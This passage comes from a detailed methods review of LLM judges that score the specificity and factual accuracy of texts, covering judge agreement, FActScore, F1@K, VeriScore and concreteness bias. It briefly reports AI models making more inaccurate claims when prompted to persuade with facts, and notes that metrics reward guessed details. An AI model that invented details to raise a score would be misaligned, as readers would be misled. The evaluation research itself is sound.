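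| Rank correlation for the specificity ratio | Earlier models | September 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model with Google's | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI's model with the rule-based program | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Google's model with the rule-based program | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Both models moved closer to the program as well as to each other, so they were probably following the counting rule more accurately rather than just making the same mistakes. Their item counts had a correlation of 0.75, which isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure of 0.43 because that was an average over all seven judges. The word totals also improved, to between about half the true length and the full length.

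Better models have therefore reduced both faults but removed neither. A judge that reports half the true length still doubles the density. The newer pair also agreed less on the density than on the counts. Guessed lengths may explain some of that difference, but the counts would tend to agree better anyway, because any judge finds more details in a longer call.

Counting and division are still better done in code, even with a good judge, because giving them to the judge adds a possible error and saves nothing. Recent models do count short, tidy lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. The judge is needed to decide which phrases are details, and two current models, with a correlation of 0.61, still disagree a good deal about that.

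### Self-reported confidence

The judges' confidence ratings hardly varied. About 30% were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. A researcher would therefore have trouble using low confidence to identify and discard unreliable scores.

Agreement was lower among the confident scores. Across the measures, the mean correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both judges in a pair were at or above their own median confidence, and to 0.33 under the strictest cut-off. Only six measures had enough varied scores to be included at that cut-off. Selecting confident scores may itself have caused some of the fall. On climate and political risk, for example, judges were most confident when they gave a call a score of zero, and a set of zeros can't be ranked. But a judge's confidence had almost no relation to how far its score was from the judges' average (a correlation of −0.08).

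Confidence ratings were more useful in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). The judge agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time when it gave its confidence the top rating, but only at about chance level when it gave a 2 or 3 out of 5. The top rating covered only 69 cases, which were probably the easier ones. Confidence may be worth collecting, but it should be checked against human labels before anyone uses it to filter specificity scores.

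Disagreement between judges isn't a reliable sign that a text is ambiguous. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether the calls the judges disagreed on also divided financial analysts or led to heavier trading, and found no significant relation.

### Dividing up the variation

Rank correlations compare judges two at a time. A method from educational testing called generalizability theory uses all the judges at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains its advantage over older methods, which treat error as a single quantity: it estimates how much each source of error contributes. For the earnings calls, the variation in scores has three parts:

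- The text share comes from calls that tend to score higher or lower with all the judges.
- The judge share comes from judges that tend to give higher or lower scores to all the calls.
- The remainder comes from judges that score a particular call higher or lower than those two tendencies would predict.

A judge that finds half as many details as the others in every call adds to the judge share. If a judge counts product names as organisations, that adds mainly to the remainder, because only some calls mention many products.

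| Measure | Text | Judge | Remainder | Relative reliability of the average | Absolute reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Specificity, holistic | 42.4% | 15.0% | 42.6% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of 13 measures | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The choice of judge accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in the specificity ratio. Only about 4% reflected agreement among the judges about which texts had higher ratios.

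The last two columns show how far averaging the judges' scores helps. Relative reliability concerns the order of the texts, and absolute reliability concerns the scores themselves. With T, J and R for the text, judge and remainder shares, and k for the number of judges,

relative reliability = T ÷ (T + R/k)

absolute reliability = T ÷ (T + J/k + R/k).

For the specificity ratio with seven judges, relative reliability is 3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 27.9/7), or 0.49. This formula omits the judge share, 68.3, because a judge that is equally strict with every text doesn't change the order of the texts. Absolute reliability includes the judge share and is 3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 68.3/7 + 27.9/7), or 0.22. Both values are below a common standard of 0.80.

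Relative reliability is enough if the same judges score every text and only the ranking matters. Absolute reliability matters if a project sets a fixed threshold, such as five details per hundred words, or compares its scores with scores from a different set of judges.

By the same formulas, a project using the holistic score would need about four judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 for rankings and six for levels. With the ratio, it would need 29 for rankings and 99 for levels, and there aren't 99 independently developed language models to choose from.

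Those figures apply to ratios that include the guessed word totals. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from using true totals. It predicts the relative reliability of an average over k judges as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the judges' mean correlation, if each judge's scores are first put on a common scale. With seven judges, it gives 0.68 when r is 0.23 and 0.86 when r is 0.47. Dividing by the true totals could therefore make the average good enough for ranking, but the levels still wouldn't be meaningful while one judge typically finds 12 details and another finds 100.

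### Repeated runs, new versions and different models

The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the remainder combines a judge's consistent reading of a call with chance differences between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) warns that a single-run design can't measure its noise, so it uses three runs.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated disagreement between judges from variation between runs by having 12 judges score 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays three times each. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, disagreements over particular essays for 14.3%, and repeated runs for 7.8%. The ratings used a temperature of 0.7, which accounted for at least 38% of the variation between runs for every judge also tested at 0. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remainder in the earnings-call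 study, which used a temperature of 0.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same verdict on every run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at temperature 0 for each of 12 models. Consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of three judges on a test of chatbot answers, yet it gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

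Consistency between runs is also no evidence of accuracy. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran Google's Gemma 4 three times on political advertisements and obtained F1 scores that were almost identical but not very good (0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144). Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated runs made essay scores more stable, but they were still less accurate than a second trained human grader's on most of the essay sets that had one.

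Changing the model has a larger effect, even within one family. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, average scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five version changes in the study shifted scores by more than chance would explain. A company's reports could therefore seem to become vaguer in the month a project updated its judge. The project should record the exact version it used and rescore the older texts if that version changes.

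Scores also vary with the wording of the rubric. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changes such as rephrasing a prompt or choosing another model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A project that uses one judge and one prompt cannot detect this variation from its own scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that a common reliability statistic can seem to describe the judge when it mostly reflects the set of answers the judge scored.

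These differences can change a study's conclusions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the choice of model as "an implicit choice of a particular error profile". Boustanifar and Mansouri used the same calls and the same regression to relate each of seven judges' specificity ratios to the company's share-price return around the call. With the ratios from Mistral's or OpenAI's model, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with a statistically significant increase in return of about 0.4 percentage points. With the ratios from any of the other five models, there was no significant relation.

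### Averaging several judges

Camuffo and colleagues recommend spreading the scoring across several prompts, repeated runs and models. If the budget is limited, the essay results suggest adding models before repeating runs, since the choice of judge caused much more of the variation. Each judge's scores should be put on a common scale before averaging, or the judge with the widest spread will dominate the ranking.

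Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 3.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates a similar figure, 3.5, for a panel of ten open models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates between 2.0 and 2.5 for nine models from seven families. In the second study, the panel did no better overall than its best single member, and adding judges beyond five barely helped. Both studies used judges to choose between options or assign labels, so the figures may differ for judges that count details.

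The reliability formulas can't detect mistakes that all the judges share. If all seven judges leave out "140 people" because none of their categories covers it, they agree perfectly on a count of five for the Calder passage, and the formulas attribute that agreement to the text. High reliability therefore means that a similar set of judges would probably give similar scores, but those scores could all be wrong in the same way.

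A different kind of program can be a more useful second judge than another language model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared five language-model judges with RoBERTa, a smaller, older model that they had trained on labelled examples, on a set of tweets that people had labelled civil or uncivil. Of the tweets that at least one of two language models got wrong, both got 52% wrong on average, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. When a language model was paired with RoBERTa, the overlap was 24%. RoBERTa correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five language models mislabelled.

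The five judges would have outvoted RoBERTa on all 182 of those tweets. Specificity scoring doesn't need a vote, because a person can settle any detail that appears on only some lists.

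## Separating true details from false ones

Judges can agree on every detail in a text and still give a high score to a text that is wrong. Suppose someone who knows nothing about Calder Freight's depot makes up the facts:

> In June 2023 Calder Freight opened a depot in Hull, its third in northern England. It cost about £19 million and employs 260 people. Turnover rose sharply last year.

This version has six details in 29 words, the same as the original, so it gets the same score. Scoring by density alone would therefore give a writer who guessed the cost a higher score than a careful writer who left it out because it was uncertain.

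### What happens when models add more facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of telling language models to use more facts in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, which tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. The researchers gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies at random, including the information prompt, an instruction to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.

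GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated claims rated above 50 as accurate.

To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their average counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's, and their average accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84. These are good results, but the messages all came from one version of GPT-4o. The researchers also selected messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims and from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. The counts could also correlate without the model and the fact-checkers having found the same claims.

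The information prompt increased the number of claims and made them less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

With the information prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At exactly 25 and 10 claims, accurate claims would have risen from about 8 to between 15 and 16, and inaccurate ones from about 2 to between 9 and 10. A density score would count both increases as improvements.

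The pattern was similar in the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 across all conditions.

More claims don't always mean lower accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar two-stage check to newer models, which made about 37 claims per conversation. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A high density of claims is therefore not evidence of accuracy or inaccuracy, so accuracy has to be checked separately.

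Readers can't be relied on to separate true details from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

### From details to claims

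A detail such as "£12 million" can't be true or false on its own. The claim that the depot cost about £12 million can. Checking a text for truth therefore starts with turning it into claims, and most methods follow the same steps:

1. Split the text into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Drop the claims that no evidence could settle.
3. Find evidence for each remaining claim.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports it.
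5. Combine the share of supported claims with their number.

The original Calder passage contains five claims that someone could check:

- Calder Freight opened a depot in Leeds.
- Calder Freight's Leeds depot opened in March 2025.
- Calder Freight's Leeds depot is its third in northern England.
- Calder Freight's Leeds depot cost about £12 million.
- Calder Freight's Leeds depot employs 140 people.

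The claim about turnover is excluded because "sharply" and "last year" are too vague to check. The passage has six details but only five claims, since the first claim contains both "Calder Freight" and "Leeds". The third claim depends on the word "third", which the model rubric doesn't count as a detail. To find out how many of its details are true, a project should therefore record which details belong to each claim.

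### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this method that most later ones build on. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences are too large, because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in the study mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The score for a text is its factual precision:

FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts.

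A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer. The method assumes that there is no dispute about whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The researchers chose short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

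In one study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into individual claims, averaging 26 to 41 depending on the system, and checked them at a cost of about $4 per biography. The share of correct claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which searched the web. Current models would presumably do better. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start, which matters for anyone scoring long texts.

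The researchers then automated the check. A program retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and a language model decided whether each fact was true. The best version came within two percentage points of the human score, but which version was best depended on which system had written the biographies.

A nearly correct overall score can also hide errors in individual verdicts. As a judge, ChatGPT with retrieved passages was better at individual facts than a smaller open model. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so it scored ChatGPT's biographies at 65.1% instead of 58.3%. When the smaller model was combined with a second statistical check, its mistakes were more evenly balanced and largely cancelled out, giving 58.7%. This combination can compare whole systems, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a particular date is wrong.

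FActScore's weakness is that it measures precision but not quantity, so a biography with one safe fact scores 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts beside the score. In their tests, the open models Alpaca and Vicuna had very similar precision at the same size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about three times as many facts.

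### SAFE and F1@K

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method beyond biographies. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and removes any that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for evidence and judges each remaining fact. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample is typical, SAFE misjudged at least 7% of all the facts.

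SAFE also came with a score that includes quantity. Ideally, this would be recall, the share of all the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. But as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, no one can list every fact that an open question calls for. SAFE's score uses a target number of facts, K, instead. If T is the number of facts in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports,

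precision = S ÷ T

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If no facts are supported, the score is 0.

In a simple example, a question has three answers, and each detail in them makes up one claim. Answer A has 12 details, of which six are true. Answer B has six details, all true. Answer C has 18 details, of which 12 are true.

| Answer | Details | True details | Precision | F1@K at K = 6 | F1@K at K = 12 |
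|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A and B each contain six true details, but A also contains six false ones. A plain count of details therefore ranks A well above B, while F1@K ranks B above A at both K = 6 and K = 12. At K = 6, A has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. At K = 12, its recall and score both fall to 0.5.

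### What choosing K decides

K sets how many true details are enough. At K = 6, B gets a perfect score and beats C. At K = 12, B is only half complete, and C scores higher even though a third of its details are false. Once an answer has K true details, its score depends only on precision.

The choice of K could also change whether the information prompt scores higher than another prompt. With the same round figures for GPT-4o as before, a conversation with the information prompt has 25 claims, 62% of them accurate, and one with another prompt has 10 claims, 78% of them accurate. The other prompt scores higher at K = 5, with 0.88 against 0.77, but the information prompt does at K = 20, with 0.69 against 0.52.

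A high K still rewards some guessing. When an answer has fewer than K true details, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K).

Adding a detail then raises the expected score whenever the detail's chance of being true is more than half the current score. B scores 0.67 at K = 12, so any guess with a better than one-in-three chance of being true would raise its expected score. If B's writer added six guesses and three were right, the score would rise to 0.75. F1@K gives less incentive to invent details than a plain count does, but a writer optimising for the score still has a reason to guess.

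Researchers choose K in different ways. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, with prompts that ask for as many details and examples as possible. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares, calculated separately for each type of question, so K is 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed set of reference facts instead of using a median.

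Using a median makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If several models with longer answers are added and raise the median from 6 to 12, B's score falls from 1.0 to 0.67, although B's answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours long answers. In their results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 out of 100, while another averaged 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

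For a specificity project, it is better to fix K in advance, based on how many details a reader needs, and use the same value for every text. If there is no good reason to choose a particular K, the project can report precision and the number of supported details separately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does this instead of calculating recall from K.

### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE start by extracting everything in a text, including statements that no one could check. In one comparison, SAFE's output included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports the last of these, the text gets credit four times for one statement.

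VeriScore, developed by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the time, place and other qualifications needed to identify it. The extraction model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with the names they refer to. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results.

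Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The test wasn't entirely fair to SAFE, because the researchers skipped its relevance check to save time and money. In a separate test, VeriScore extracted claims selectively, finding 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories.

The study also showed how little "unsupported" means. Human annotators compared 320 claims with the search results:

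| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore combines the last two verdicts into "unsupported". The search results neither confirmed nor contradicted nearly all of the claims it labels this way, so some of them may be true. One such claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned the two together.

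A specificity project should therefore use three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found. Treating "not found" as false would penalise a text for obscure but correct details, which are often the most informative. Search results also change, so a project should save the evidence with each verdict. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reused the fact-checking method from the persuasion experiments, warns that accuracy can differ between studies because different information was online at the time.

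### Changes since 2024

VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* runs it with GPT-5, for example. Later work has mostly tried to make checking more efficient or to correct one of the steps.

Cost was a serious obstacle. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with the original prompts. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small open model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another method, FaStFact, which skips the search when a model is confident about a claim. This saves money, but the verdict then comes from the model's memory, which can be very inaccurate, at least with an old model. When Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT no passages from Wikipedia, it rated 82.1% of InstructGPT's facts as true, nearly twice the human figure of 42.5%.

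Recent models split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims and found only one that misrepresented the original text and 13 that made no sense without their context. Kartáč and colleagues checked how their system split 120 passages from veterinary answers and found problems in 11. Correcting the splits changed the average score by only 0.006.

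*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a model did not split a complicated statement into separate claims, it tended to mark the whole statement as supported on partial evidence. For example, a judge might accept "the Leeds depot cost about £12 million and employs 140 people" because a press release confirms the cost, even if the headcount is false.

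*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting real-world claims into parts improved the verdicts when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels. When the evidence was about the claim as a whole, or the labels for the parts contained errors, splitting made no difference or made the verdicts worse. The program should therefore search separately for the depot's cost and its number of staff, instead of attaching the same general article to both.

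Relevance has proved harder to handle. Song and colleagues dropped SAFE's relevance check partly because it removed claims that could be verified. But without one, a text can earn credit for true but irrelevant statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. The source of evidence, the choice of K and the choice of judge each changed the results more than any of the training methods did. A sensible compromise is to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant and calculate the score with and without the irrelevant ones, so that a faulty filter can't remove good claims unnoticed.

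Other researchers have replaced K with a list of what the answer should contain. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls a fixed number of facts a coarse measure and looks for specific omissions by comparing the answer with a set of documents. In one version, a model writes questions about the documents, answers them once from the documents and once from the text being judged, and compares the results. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also takes its facts from sources and weights them by importance, which isn't possible with a fixed number.

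Even if a judge confirms every claim in a text, it can miss an error in how the claims fit together, such as correct milestones in the wrong order. In GAMUT, Chen and colleagues check the order of steps separately to catch such errors.

### What the judge has to see

Some projects skip the search for evidence and ask a judge whether a text looks accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used seven public datasets to measure how much worse judges do without source material. They gave the same judges the same outputs with and without it.

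In one example, a chatbot was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest,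 also did little better than chance without the document.

How much a judge benefits from seeing the source depends on the task. Seeing it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. For translations from English, the judge found fewer errors when it saw the original sentence.

A judge can find almost as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it, if that part contains the sentences closest to the claim. For 166 answers to questions, the researchers gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the shorter source missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When they removed those sentences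 and kept the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled.

Giving a judge the wrong source does more harm than giving it none. When the judge received passages belonging to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It also found more of the real errors, but only because it flagged more overall. A program should therefore check that the retrieved document is about the right company, person or event before using the verdict.

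**Adding a reference answer.** Many projects already have a good answer written by a person, and giving it to the judge seems an obvious improvement. In a test on news summaries, it made the judge worse:

| What the judge saw with the summary | Correct sentences flagged as wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 80% | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
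| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from providing the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the summary with the reference because this was easier than searching the article. A summary can correctly mention a fact that the reference leaves out, and the judge then treats that fact as invented. The risk is greater for specific texts because they contain more details that a reference might omit.

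A reference answer helped when each question had only one correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference alone. Reference answers are therefore useful for checking a single date or sum but poor evidence about everything else in a long text.

The researchers also numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point. No other change in the study improved precision with so little loss of recall, and the requirement is easy to add to a judge that already works with numbered sentences. Like the results on shortened sources, however, this one comes from a single run with one judge.

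Revising a text to fix errors reported by a judge without the source can make the text worse. In a test of following instructions, models revised their answers using reports from a judge that saw only the answer, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without a report, the share rose from 84% to 87%. The requirements concerned matters such as length and format, so the figures don't transfer directly to factual details. On factual questions, where the judge lacked only the source material, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as when models were told to revise without a report.

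Counting overlaps between a judge's quotations and known errors can overstate how many errors the judge found. The researchers in this study first used this method on 562 errors that people had marked in 400 answers. It credited the judge without the source with finding 95% of the errors, and the judge with the source with finding 92%. The judge without the source scored well because it quoted so much of each answer that its quotations were bound to overlap the errors, even when its complaint was about something else.

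A second rule used a small language model to decide whether each complaint identified the marked error. Under this rule, the judge without the source found 65% of the marked errors, and the judge with it found 91%. No person checked these decisions, although a model from another company agreed with at least 92% of a sample. Tests that plant known errors in a text have the same weakness if they accept any overlapping quotation. They also need to count false alarms, because a judge that quotes the whole text will overlap every error in it.

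## Judges' preference for concrete wording, and texts written to score well

Concreteness bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it contains numbers or technical detail, even when the answer is worse. A judge scoring specificity should rate the Calder Freight passage above a vaguer version, because the rubric rewards detail. But if the judge is asked which of two passages is more accurate and picks the one with invented figures because it has figures, it is showing concreteness bias. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the bias is harmful because it ignores whether the details are true, which encourages models to make them up.

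### Measuring concreteness bias

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified six biases, including concreteness, by studying judges' mistakes. They gave several judges pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and looked for patterns in the wrong verdicts. They counted a pattern as a bias only if it also misled the judges on further examples. The resulting set, EvalBiasBench, has 80 pairs, about 13 for each bias. Except in the pairs on length bias, neither answer could be more than twice as long as the other, because a judge's accuracy dropped when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

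Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. For concreteness, they prepared and used the pairs in four steps:

1. They took 500 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, leaving out pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed concrete detail from the better answer and added some to the worse one, changing as little else as possible.
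3. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers. The researchers kept the 362 pairs in which it still preferred the answer that people had preferred.
4. Each judge compared the original answers and then the rewritten ones.

In a simplified example, the better answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The worse answer, "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90", contains more numbers but is wrong.

The measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

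correct verdicts that became wrong after rewriting ÷ correct verdicts before rewriting.

Auto-J 13B, an open model trained specifically for judging, judged 64.4% of the original pairs correctly, or about 233. After the rewriting, it got about 175 of those wrong (75.1%). The table gives the same rate for pairs in which the rewriting changed length instead of detail.

| Judge | Correct before rewriting (concreteness pairs) | Overturned by detail | Overturned by length |
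|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 79.0% | 1.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 84.0% | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.9% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 12.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus 7B | 60.8% | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 64.4% | 75.1% | 73.8% |

Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by only about one verdict, so their order isn't meaningful. The gap between them and the last two judges is much larger. Prometheus, like Auto-J, is a small model trained for judging, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that such training teaches judges to rely on surface features. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model about as large as Prometheus, had a rate of only 15.9%.

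The researchers also tested seven reward models, which score an answer with a single number and mostly serve to train other models. The share of their correct verdicts that was overturned ranged from 7.8% to 38.2%. Accuracy on the original pairs did not predict this share well. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B judged 82.0% of the original pairs correctly, and 18.9% of those correct verdicts were overturned. Another built on the same model judged 80.1% correctly, but only 7.9% were overturned.

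One weakness of the rate is that it counts every correct verdict that turns wrong, including those that would have changed by chance. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of its apparent sensitivity cancels out. Auto-J changed 1,149 from right to wrong and 201 from wrong to right, which is clearly a bias.

The other weakness is that removing detail can make a good answer worse, so a judge that then changes its verdict may be right. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro guards against this, but it also excludes any pair in which the added detail misled Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The remaining pairs may therefore be easier than average, and the rates for strong judges may be too low.

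### Newer judges

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence about newer ones, since its 21 judges include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, choosing an overall winner and saying which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, clarity and factual accuracy. They assessed each attribute in a separate call and judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The researchers used an attribute verdict only if it was the same both times.

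Nineteen judges compared two answers giving advice on home workouts. Eight preferred the first and eleven the second, but all 19 found the second more specific. In general, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 89.7% of the time on which answer was more specific, compared with 64.2% for factual accuracy. These percentages leave out many difficult cases because they count only verdicts that were steady for both judges, which was true in 40.5% of such comparisons for specificity and 14.8% for factual accuracy. Choosing the more specific of two texts is also easier than scoring one, which may be why agreement looks so much better here than it did for the counted ratio on earnings calls.

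Cao and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choice. On a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1, specificity had a weight of 0.59, factual accuracy 1.15 and correctness of the final answer 3.94. Judges in this group don't seem to choose winners mainly by specificity. But the attributes also include "detail level" (0.65) and "informativeness" (1.00), which overlap with specificity and probably share its influence.

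A preference for specific answers is often correct. When judges gave steady verdicts, the more specific answer was the better one according to the reference labels about 64% of the time. Concreteness bias shows only when the more specific answer is worse. JudgeBiasBench deliberately creates such cases, but *JudgeProfile* doesn't, so low weights in ordinary comparisons can't prove that a new judge would resist false detail.

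### Length and invented references

A judge that seems to prefer specific answers may simply prefer long ones. All the general-purpose judges in JudgeBiasBench were more sensitive to length than to detail, and o4-mini's sensitivity rate was more than five times as high for length as for detail.

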